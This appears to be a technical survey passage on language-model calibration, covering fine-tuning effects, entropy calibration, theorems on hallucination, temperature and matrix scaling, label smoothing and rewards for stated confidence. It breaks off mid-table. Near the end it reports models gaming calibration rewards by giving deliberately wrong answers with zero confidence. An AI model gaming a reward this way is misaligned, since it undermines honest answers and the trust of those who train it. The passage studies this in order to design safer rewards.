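Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, so we might expect it to preserve calibration. In the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, it mostly did. Huang and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU, where several open models were visibly more overconfident after instruction tuning than before. The damage depended heavily on the instructions. These are the ECEs on MMLU after they fine-tuned two base models on three collections:

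| Base model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.038 |

Huang and colleagues argue that MMLU lies outside the distribution of the fine-tuning data. They cite an upper bound on the error outside that distribution, which loosens as a network's internal features become more alike, and earlier work in which fine-tuning made those features more alike. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) gives the same explanation for miscalibration on translated versions of MMLU. However, a looser upper bound allows more miscalibration but does not show that any occurs.

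Log loss rewards calibration only on the kind of text it scores, so a model may be poorly calibrated on other text. Xie and colleagues trained on the same tasks they tested, and calibration improved greatly. But distance from the training data cannot fully explain poor calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* found that the improvement carried over to data of a different kind, and the questions that Nakkiran and colleagues used to test the Mistral models were presumably not typical of the fine-tuning data either.

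Calibration may also depend on which event the probability describes. On MMLU, the confidence is the probability of a single answer letter, but few conversations in an instruction dataset have a bare letter as the reply. Nakkiran and colleagues used full-sentence answers, which are closer to an assistant's normal replies, and grouped them by meaning. Fine-tuning could distort the probabilities of the letters while leaving those of the meanings nearly intact.

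Long training is another possible cause. Developers may train on a small instruction dataset several times, and the loss on new text can then rise while the training loss keeps falling, as happened with the old image classifiers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared the first and last rounds of fine-tuning across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score. The scores became worse in 110 of them, just over half, and only two of those changes were statistically significant. The study appears to measure how well confidence ranks answers, so it is only indirect evidence about calibration.

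There is also less evidence that supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration than that base models are calibrated. It comes mainly from one Mistral family, in which the fine-tuned model was better calibrated than the DPO version but was not shown to match the base model everywhere. An earlier version of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "RL instruction-tuning" for the loss of calibration, whereas the ICLR 2026 abstract refers to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. Someone who fine-tunes a calibrated base model with log loss has reason to expect calibration on tasks like those in the new data, but should measure it again on any others.

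## Calibration of whole generated texts and its link to false statements

Log loss favours calibration on the text it scores, which in pretraining is mostly text written by people. When a model generates text, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so the context increasingly consists of the model's own output. Good calibration on human-written contexts does not necessarily carry over to contexts the model has generated.

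### Small errors over many steps

The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, including tokens that could not occur in the context. Suppose a model gives these impossible tokens a total probability of 0.001 at every step and divides the other 0.999 among the possible tokens in the right proportions. Its log loss on human text is only about 0.001 nats per token above the minimum. But about 63% of the 1,000-token texts it generates contain at least one impossible token, because the probability of generating none is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37.

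After an impossible token, the model has to continue a text that nobody would have written, and training never scored its predictions on such texts. The tokens that follow may be plausible again, or they may be even stranger.

If every next-token distribution were exactly right, the chain rule would make the distribution over whole texts right too. Calibration is a weaker condition, since even a model that always predicts the overall token frequencies is calibrated on human text.

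### Entropy calibration

Since nobody can test canonical calibration directly, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared two averages instead. If $p$ is the model's distribution over texts and $q$ is the distribution of human texts, the model is *entropy calibrated* when

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) \;=\; -\sum_y q(y)\log p(y).$$

Both sides average $-\log p(y)$. The left side, the model's entropy, averages it over texts the model generates, and the right side, the log loss, averages it over texts people write. The two can differ even for a single token, as the weather example shows. Suppose that what people write after "Tomorrow:" follows the model's probabilities at temperature 1.

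| Temperature | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

At temperature 2 the entropy is too high, and at 0.5 it is too low. Too much entropy tends to make long texts incoherent, and too little tends to make them repetitive.

If a model is canonically calibrated in human contexts, its average entropy there equals its log loss, because each token comes next as often as the model predicts. Any gap that appears during generation must then come from the contexts the model wrote. Braverman and colleagues found large gaps in four models. The table gives the exponentials of the two averages per token, which we can read as the number of equally likely choices.

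| Model and training text | Human text | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| Recurrent network, Billion Word | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, Billion Word | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

They also proved a limit on how large the gap can be, but it is of little use for long texts. With an excess log loss of 0.001 nats per token, 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 15 nats per token, but no distribution over that vocabulary has an entropy above 10.8 nats. A gap of several nats can still occur. Suppose the almost perfect model writes only uniformly random tokens after its first impossible token, and human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token. On average, 37% of the tokens in a 1,000-token text come after the switch, which raises the average entropy to about 5.9 nats per token.

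Entropy calibration is only one equation, and a bad model can satisfy it. The constant forecaster satisfies it because its entropy and its log loss are the same in every context.

### Why larger models improve slowly

The models in the table are old and small. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with base models from four families, with 410 million to about 70 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens of human text and writing up to 1,024 more. The log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly along the text, while the entropy of the models' own continuations kept rising.

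Cao and colleagues explain the effect of size with a simplified model of training. A learner sees $m$ tokens, and the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. When the learner later writes a token that it saw only once, it loses the thread and its entropy jumps. Tokens seen about once are those with a probability near $1/m$, and there are roughly $m^{1/\alpha}$ of them, so their share of the training text is proportional to

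$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

Ten times as much data roughly halves this share if $\alpha$ is 1.5, but hardly changes it if $\alpha$ is close to 1, because more data keeps adding new rare tokens. Ordinary prose has a heavy tail of this kind, and code has a lighter one. The last three columns of the next table give the exponent with which calibration error scales with model size.

| Text | $\alpha$ | Predicted | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 |
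|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.50 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

A power of −0.13 means that a model ten times larger has about 26% less error. At a power of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times the scale.

The slow improvement on prose is well supported, since it appears in all four families. The explanation is more tentative because it rests on three kinds of text, two of which behave alike, and the formula strictly requires $\alpha$ to be above 1, but the Wikipedia value is not. The theory also concerns the amount of training data, whereas the experiments compare models of different sizes. The Pythia models all trained on the same text and differed only in the number of parameters.

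### Removing the tail

Language models can produce long, coherent texts partly because most systems do not sample from the full distribution. Top-k and nucleus sampling are forms of *truncation sampling*, which removes tokens below a probability threshold that can vary with context.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* gives a condition under which truncation removes every impossible token. Suppose the model never gives a token less than a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. The possible tokens then receive at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total, and because the probabilities sum to one, an impossible token can receive at most

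$$1 - e^{-\delta}.$$

Any threshold at or above this value is therefore safe. For example, if the model never underestimates a token's probability by more than 5%, a threshold of 0.05 is enough.

The same threshold also deletes real possibilities. If 100 tokens are equally likely to come next, each has a probability of about 0.01, and a threshold of 0.05 deletes them all. No threshold can keep a good token while removing a worse one with a higher probability. The paper's alternative uses the softmax bottleneck to work out which tokens must be possible, so it can keep a token with probability 0.17 while rejecting one with 0.33. In a pilot with GPT-2, it did better than ordinary truncation at restrictive settings but had mixed results elsewhere.

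The theorem does not fully explain why truncation works in practice. Some of the GPT-2 tests used thresholds of at most 0.002, which would be provably safe only if the model never underestimated a token by more than about 0.2%. Small thresholds probably help because they remove most of the impossible tokens.

Truncation makes a calibrated model miscalibrated on human text. Suppose nucleus sampling keeps 95% of a calibrated model's probability at each step. It then gives zero probability to a set of tokens that people write 5% of the time, and raises the probability of every other token by about 5%. The probability that a human text of 100 tokens contains only permitted tokens is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The rest of such texts would have infinite log loss.

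Lowering the temperature also reduces diversity, although it doesn't remove any possible outputs. When Cao and colleagues reduced the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8, entropy fell and log loss rose. They treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity because a model can keep it low only by giving some probability to everything people write. The temperature that made entropy equal log loss was similar for small and large models. Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss, and left the largest models with too little entropy.

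### Calibrating without losing diversity

This loss of diversity is avoidable in principle. Braverman and colleagues proved that applying a temperature to whole texts, instead of to each token, can make a model entropy calibrated without raising its log loss. The method raises the probability of every complete text to the same power and rescales, choosing the power that gives the lowest log loss. A small change in the power then has no effect on the loss, which is true exactly when entropy and log loss are equal.

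Whole-text temperature differs from token-by-token temperature because it takes account of what may follow each token. Suppose a reply starts with "Yes" or "Well", each with probability 0.5. "Yes" ends the reply, while "Well" leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each full reply starting with "Well" has probability 0.05. A temperature of 0.5 applied to the first token leaves both options at 0.5 because they are equally likely. Applied to whole texts, it squares the probability of each full reply before rescaling, which raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.91.

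Rescaling over all possible texts is far too much work for a real model. Cao and colleagues replace it with an adjustment at each step. If $H$ is the entropy of the rest of the text after a given token, that token's new probability is proportional to

$$p^{\,1+a}\, e^{-aH},$$

where $a$ controls the strength. With $a = 1$, "Yes" has $H = 0$ and "Well" has $H = \log 10$, which again gives "Yes" 0.91. They prove that if other models can learn to predict $H$ accurately, a procedure whose running time grows only polynomially brings entropy close to log loss without raising the log loss. Their version needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. For 1,000 positions and 100,000 tokens, that is 100 million predictors. The proof therefore shows that calibration and diversity are compatible, but it does not give developers a usable method.

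### Facts that appear only once

None of these methods reliably removes false statements. A wrong date of birth consists of ordinary tokens, and a model with no information about the right date may give every date about the same probability. Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must state some falsehoods of this kind. In this literature, a *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement.

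The theorem covers text written without a prompt. It assumes that each training document states at most one fact, that every statement in the training text is true, and that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. For example, what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, unlike the sum of two numbers.

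The proof depends on how often new text states a fact that is missing from the training text. To estimate this, suppose we hide one training document at random. Its fact is missing from the others exactly when no other document states it. The share of training documents whose fact appears only once, the *monofact rate*, is therefore a good estimate of how often the next document will state a new fact. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

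Suppose the monofact rate is 20%. New human text then states unseen facts about 20% of the time, and a calibrated model has to give unseen statements about the same total probability. Since it cannot tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. Apart from small correction terms,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration}.$$

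A model is calibrated in this sense if, among all statements it generates with the same probability, the average frequency in human text equals that probability. This doesn't compare the model's confidence with how often the statements are true. A model that only repeats its training text never states a falsehood, but it gives unseen facts zero probability. If people state such facts 20% of the time, the model's miscalibration is at least 0.2, and the lower bound on its rate of false statements falls to zero.

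### A bound for birthdays

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the rate of false statements is uninformative for birthdays. At 99% confidence, the bound subtracts a term equal to 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, which is 0.82 when there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a version that works for birthdays and also allows prompts and "I don't know" answers.

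The proof turns the model into a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of possible falsehoods. Half of the test set consists of true statements, sampled in proportion to how often people write them, and the other half consists of random falsehoods. Let $a$ be the fraction of falsehoods above the threshold and $b$ the fraction of true statements below it.

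Each falsehood above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/E$, so their total probability is at least $a$. If the model's total probability above the threshold matches that of human text, its total below must match too, because both distributions sum to one. The model therefore puts about $b$ below the threshold. True statements can account for little of this probability, since there are few of them and each has at most $1/E$, so most of it goes to falsehoods. The model thus states falsehoods at a rate of at least about $a + b$, twice the classifier's error rate. For arbitrary facts missing from the training text, no classifier can do much better than chance.

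This argument requires calibration at only one threshold, which is a much weaker condition than a low ECE. Kalai and colleagues show that log loss favours calibration at that threshold, using the same kind of rescaling argument that Nakkiran and colleagues use for answers.

Suppose 20% of $N$ training examples give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the training data. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least the value in the last row of this table minus the miscalibration at the threshold.

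| | $N$ = 1 million | $N$ = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples with a one-off birthday | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Subtract $2/364$ | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Subtract $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ | 0.118 | 0.015 |
| **Lower bound** | 0.077 | 0.180 |

A second part of the theorem describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so the bound could not be much higher. The 20% is a share of examples, not people. If 80 of 100 examples give one celebrity's birthday and the other 20 each give a different person's, the share is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once.

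Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples, as few as 5%. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, and in fine-tuned language models the reduction was significant in six of eight settings.

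### Declining to answer

A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues accept this, and write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise declines makes no false statements. But it is miscalibrated in their sense, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date. If 90% of the training examples contain a date, a model that always declines has a miscalibration of 0.9, and the theorem no longer implies that it makes errors.

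The theorem therefore concerns how well a model imitates human text, and calibrated confidence does not force a model to make false statements. Suppose a model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 for a stranger's birthday. Its confidence is about 0.003, and its top answer is right about that often, so it is calibrated. The false statement arises when the system draws one date at random and presents it without the probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and received three different wrong dates. The disagreement among the replies was good reason to doubt all three.

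Post-training can also make a model less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala suggest that it reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, and cite GPT-4's drop in calibration on multiple-choice questions. This is weak evidence for the trade-off, because their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration from confidence in answer letters. Losing calibration also does not by itself make a model more truthful. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the later paper, Vempala argues that post-training that scores "I don't know" as an error both destroys calibration and encourages guessing.

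Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove under essentially the same assumptions that miscalibration is not enough to prevent false statements. Suppose there are at least 1,000 unseen statements for every fact. If a model puts 5% of its probability on unseen statements, then with 99% probability it puts at least 4.5% on falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. A model is certain to avoid these falsehoods only if it never states anything absent from the training text.

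That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. A model that can do arithmetic or check a proof can state new truths reliably, and one that can search for a document need not guess what it contains. Kalai and Vempala exclude systematic facts, such as those of arithmetic, from their theorem. They also note that the theorem does not explain invented references to books and articles, since most real titles appear many times in the training text. They suggest that a model's limited capacity may be responsible for those.

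Developers can also train a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with a risk threshold from 0, where the model always answers, to 1. On hard mathematics problems, the rate of wrong answers fell quickly as the threshold rose and reached zero at 1. A model that declined every question would also give no wrong answers, so the results at intermediate thresholds are more informative.

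## Correcting miscalibrated probabilities

A miscalibrated model can still be useful, because a record of its past predictions shows how to correct new ones. The simplest corrections take the model's distribution over $K$ outcomes and return another distribution over the same outcomes, so each is a function

$$g : \Delta^{K-1} \to \Delta^{K-1}.$$

A function that corrects a forecast using only its probability gives identical forecasts the same corrected value, so it cannot separate cases to which the model assigned the same probability. Other corrections change the model's weights or replace the softmax probability with a number that the model generates as text.

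### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern image classifiers were overconfident and that changing the temperature removed most of the error. Their method, *temperature scaling*, leaves the network alone. Its user collects labelled examples that the network did not train on and chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on them. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that this does not require the logits, because the probabilities are enough:

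$$g_T(p)_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Changing the temperature makes a forecast more or less certain by moving it along a curve between the centre of the simplex and the corner of its most likely outcome. If the forecast has a single most likely outcome and no zero probabilities, temperature scaling reaches a given entropy with the smallest possible change to the forecast, as measured by KL divergence.

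It cannot reorder the outcomes within a forecast, so it cannot correct the earlier forecaster who always announces (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for sun, rain and snow when the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

If there are more than two outcomes, changing the temperature can change how different forecasts rank by confidence. At temperature 1, the forecast (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) has higher confidence than (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), but at temperature 0.5, their confidences are 0.51 and 0.63. A new temperature can therefore change the AUROC, even though it never changes the top answer or the accuracy.

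Finding the best temperature is easy because the log loss is convex in $1/T$. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is lowest when the average entropy of the corrected forecasts equals their average log loss. This is the condition for entropy calibration from the previous section, applied to labelled examples instead of generated text.

Temperature scaling fails if the model makes no mistakes on the labelled examples. Every reduction in temperature then lowers the loss, so the best temperature is zero and all confidences become 1. This can easily happen with a small set, since a model with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

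### Vector and matrix scaling

Guo and colleagues also tested more flexible corrections. *Matrix scaling* replaces the list of logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $K$ shifts. *Vector scaling* requires $W$ to be diagonal, so each outcome has its own multiplier and shift. Either method could correct the weather forecaster by subtracting $\log 3$ from the logit for rain and adding $\log 3$ to the logit for snow. Matrix scaling can also make the new logit for snow depend on the old logit for sun.

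The table shows the ECE of five classifiers before and after each correction.

| Data | Classes | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet 110) | 10 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| News articles | 20 | 8.0% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet 110) | 100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| Birds | 200 | 9.2% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet (DenseNet 161) | 1,000 | 6.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | did not converge |

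With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 labelled images to fit them. The fitted correction matched those images but was worse than no correction on new ones. Vector scaling mostly learned nearly equal multipliers, so it was almost the same as temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro cite later work in which matrix scaling became competitive once researchers penalised large deviations from a simple correction.

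For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, matrix scaling would need about ten billion parameters and vector scaling would need 200,000. Even 200,000 is a problem, because many tokens are so rare that a sample of a few thousand sentences contains almost no information about how to correct their probabilities.

More flexible corrections can also reduce accuracy by changing the top outcome. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form $Wz + b$ that preserves the top outcome for every list of logits, aside from an added term that shifts all logits equally, which the softmax cancels. A more flexible correction that never changes the top outcome must therefore be nonlinear. For example, it could use a small network to choose a temperature for each input.

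### The same temperature for four letters and for a whole vocabulary

A temperature that corrects the probability of one event can make the probability of another wrong. Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the first is right 75% of the time. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the correct probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25.

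Now suppose one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 has a probability of 0.9, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. Each of the others has a probability of about one in a million, and its square root is about 0.001. Their square roots add up to about 100, compared with 0.95 for the top token. Rescaling the square roots to sum to 1 therefore lowers the top token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.009.

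| Temperature | Two answers | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.009 |

Real models spread the remaining probability unevenly, but the result is similar. If logits fall with the logarithm of the rank, as Narashiman and colleagues observed, and the slope is 1.5, a temperature of 2 reduces the top token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.05, and a model sampling at that temperature would soon write nonsense.

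A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected an early chat model's calibration on several tests, but we shouldn't use it as a guide for generating text with such a model. For a multiple-choice question, we should apply the fitted temperature only to the answer letters. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to 1 before applying the temperature gives the same result as rescaling them only afterwards, because the temperature acts on the ratios between them. The top 20 log-probabilities from an API are enough if they include every answer letter.

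### Answers with several wordings

When many texts express the same answer, the effect of applying a temperature at each token depends on how the model divides each answer into tokens, so the new answer probabilities can no longer be computed from the original ones alone.

Suppose a model replies "Yes" with probability 0.4 and begins its reply with "Well" with probability 0.6. After "Well", it gives one of ten other answers, all equally likely, so "Yes" is the most likely answer. *Lowering* the temperature to 0.5 makes "Well" more likely, which reduces the confidence in "Yes" from 0.40 to 0.31 and raises the entropy of the whole reply from 2.05 to 2.21 nats. Mattei and Loureiro give a similar example with two tokens and argue that temperature is an unreliable control for the diversity of generated text.

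This may be uncommon in practice. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that fitting a single token temperature consistently improved the calibration of answers grouped by meaning and the separation of right answers from wrong ones. The fitted temperature did better than commonly used fixed temperatures and more complicated token-level corrections.

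An alternative is to correct the answer's probability after estimating it from repeated samples. We could raise each answer's share of the responses to the power $1/T$ and rescale, but if all 50 responses agree, the confidence stays at 1 at every temperature. It is better to learn directly how often answers with a given share are right. Guo and colleagues describe three older methods that do this for any score:

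- *Histogram binning* sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin.
- *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases, so a higher score never receives a lower probability.
- *Platt scaling* fits a logistic curve with two parameters.

If unanimous answers are right 85% of the time, binning gives all of them a confidence of 0.85.

### Changing the model instead

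A correction fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with a confidence of 0.9, and is right 75% of the time on trivia and 90% of the time on arithmetic. A temperature of 2 would lower its confidence to 0.75, which is correct for trivia but 15 points too low for arithmetic.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct overconfidence by changing the model's weights. They train the network with log loss on labelled examples, while a second procedure adjusts a separate multiplier and shift for each token to increase the entropy of the predictions on other inputs, which need no labels. In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all overconfident after preference training, the method did especially well on unfamiliar kinds of question. But entropy doesn't depend on whether the answers are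 right, so increasing it would also flatten the predictions of a model that was already calibrated. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can flatten predictions too much, and they rely on the log loss to limit this.

*Label smoothing* changes the loss in ordinary fine-tuning. It trains the model as if each observed token had a probability of only $1-\varepsilon$ and the remaining $\varepsilon$ belonged equally to the whole vocabulary. If token $y$ came next, the loss is

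$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log p_y \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\log p_i.$$

Huang and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and measured calibration on MMLU after fine-tuning three base models on the Tulu 3 instructions.

| Base model | ECE, ordinary loss | ECE, smoothed loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
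| Llama 3 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% | 64.6% |

These gains are large and barely reduce accuracy, but the reason for them is less clear. If the true distribution is $q$, the smoothed loss is lowest at $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon/V$, which for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is a tenth of the way from $q$ to the centre of the simplex. A token that is certain to come next should then receive only 0.9, so the ideal smoothed model is miscalibrated over the vocabulary. But Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so the four answer letters receive almost none of the remaining tenth. After rescaling over those letters, the ideal smoothed model would have practically the same confidence as the ideal ordinary one. The gain may instead come from how smoothing affects imperfect training. On memorised examples, ordinary log loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct token's logit and the others grows,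 whereas the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of about 14.7.

Label smoothing can only make a model less confident, so it cannot help one that is underconfident, as base models are when they reason through mathematics problems. Its benefit also shrank as Llama 3 models got smaller, from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion to 1 billion, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the entropy floor. Computing the smoothed loss can also take a lot of memory because it depends on every logit. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma's vocabulary, a standard implementation used 28 gigabytes, but Huang and colleagues wrote one that needs about 1.2.

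### Training towards known distributions

When a prompt gives the odds, developers can train the model directly on the correct distribution. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) did this with requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread.

One version of the method calculates a target probability for every token. Suppose the model should write 10, 12 or 25 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, one digit at a time. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. Training reduces the KL divergence between these targets and the model's next-token distributions. The other version draws numbers from the target distribution and trains on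 them with log loss. It worked about as well but used ten times as many training steps, because each draw contains less information than a full distribution.

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models from four families on 24 types of distribution and tested them on 12 others. They measured how far the sampled numbers would have to move, on average, to match the target distribution. Both versions typically reduced this distance by a factor of two to four. Without this training, no single temperature gave a model both valid numbers and a good fit. Even the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, beat the trained version only for the smallest model.

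The training also changed how models answered requests that state no distribution, such as a request to name a random city. In Qwen3 14B, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 3.5 to 536 on average, and the share of distinct answers in 100 attempts rose from 11% to 49%. In most models, log loss on ordinary text improved or hardly changed, so the training did not flatten every distribution. However, many models became worse at arithmetic word problems, possibly because they had practised giving short answers without reasoning.

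This training matches the model's outputs to a requested distribution. The study did not test whether confidence in factual answers also became more accurate. If the distribution is written down and its outcomes can be listed, a random number generator can sample from it exactly and with less compute.

### Working backwards from phrases

In Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, the model's probabilities are a distorted measurement of the correct ones, and the task is to undo the distortion. This approach, *inverse calibration*, first adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, such as "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" for a patient's record. After rescaling over the $K$ listed meanings to get $p$, it estimates the correct distribution $\pi$ from

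$$\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_K} = \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} A_{kj}\,\log\frac{p_j}{p_K} + b_k, \qquad k = 1,\dots,K-1.$$

This is matrix scaling applied to a probability distribution over a few meanings. With three meanings, it has six parameters, so a few hundred cases are enough to fit it.

Dixon fitted the map on 240 simulated cases with known correct distributions and tested it on 100 new ones, using two small OpenAI models. Before correction, the entropy of the models' probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the correct distributions, but afterwards the correlation was 0.74. Cases with a known correct distribution are rare outside simulations, but we could fit the same map to ordinary labels by minimizing log loss.

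Correcting a distortion can also magnify errors. If the model shrinks all differences in log odds to a tenth of their proper size, the correction must multiply those differences, and any noise in them, by ten. Rescaling magnifies errors further when the listed phrases have little total probability. By Dixon's bound, phrase errors totalling 0.03 can change the rescaled probabilities by up to 0.075 if the listed meanings cover 80% of the probability, and by up to 0.30 if they cover 20%.

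The correction also depends on the prompt. Rewording the evidence left the result within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions reduced these figures to 71% and 81%.

### Confidence stated in words

We can ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be right, instead of reading its probabilities, and then test that number. Without training, such numbers can be poor. In an experiment on 200 market summaries, Dixon found that the meaning with the highest phrase probability matched the reference label 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the meaning with the highest stated probability.

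Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence accurately. They used reinforcement learning with a reward that subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward for a correct answer. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = a - (c-a)^2.$$

Suppose the chosen answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Averaging over the two cases gives an expected reward of

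$$p - \bigl[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by setting its stated probability $c$ to $p$, the true probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

Some scoring rules lack this second property. A model can always get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0. The table shows the highest expected reward for an answer under three schemes.

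| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When log loss is the calibration penalty, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward than an honest attempt if the chance of success is below about 0.65. With twice the Brier score, the threshold is 0.5. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models exploit such rewards on some questions in practical datasets, while rewards without the loophole were resistant to this exploitation.

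They also describe a way to construct safe rewards from a quiz. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above $t$, averaging its score over many values of $t$ gives a reward for stated confidence. When the weight on each $t$ is $2(1-t)$, this average is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Other weights penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and in Tan and colleagues' experiments the trained models tended to err in the expected direction.

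Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answers to many questions became uncertain. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other data | AUROC, other data |
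|---|---|---|---|---|
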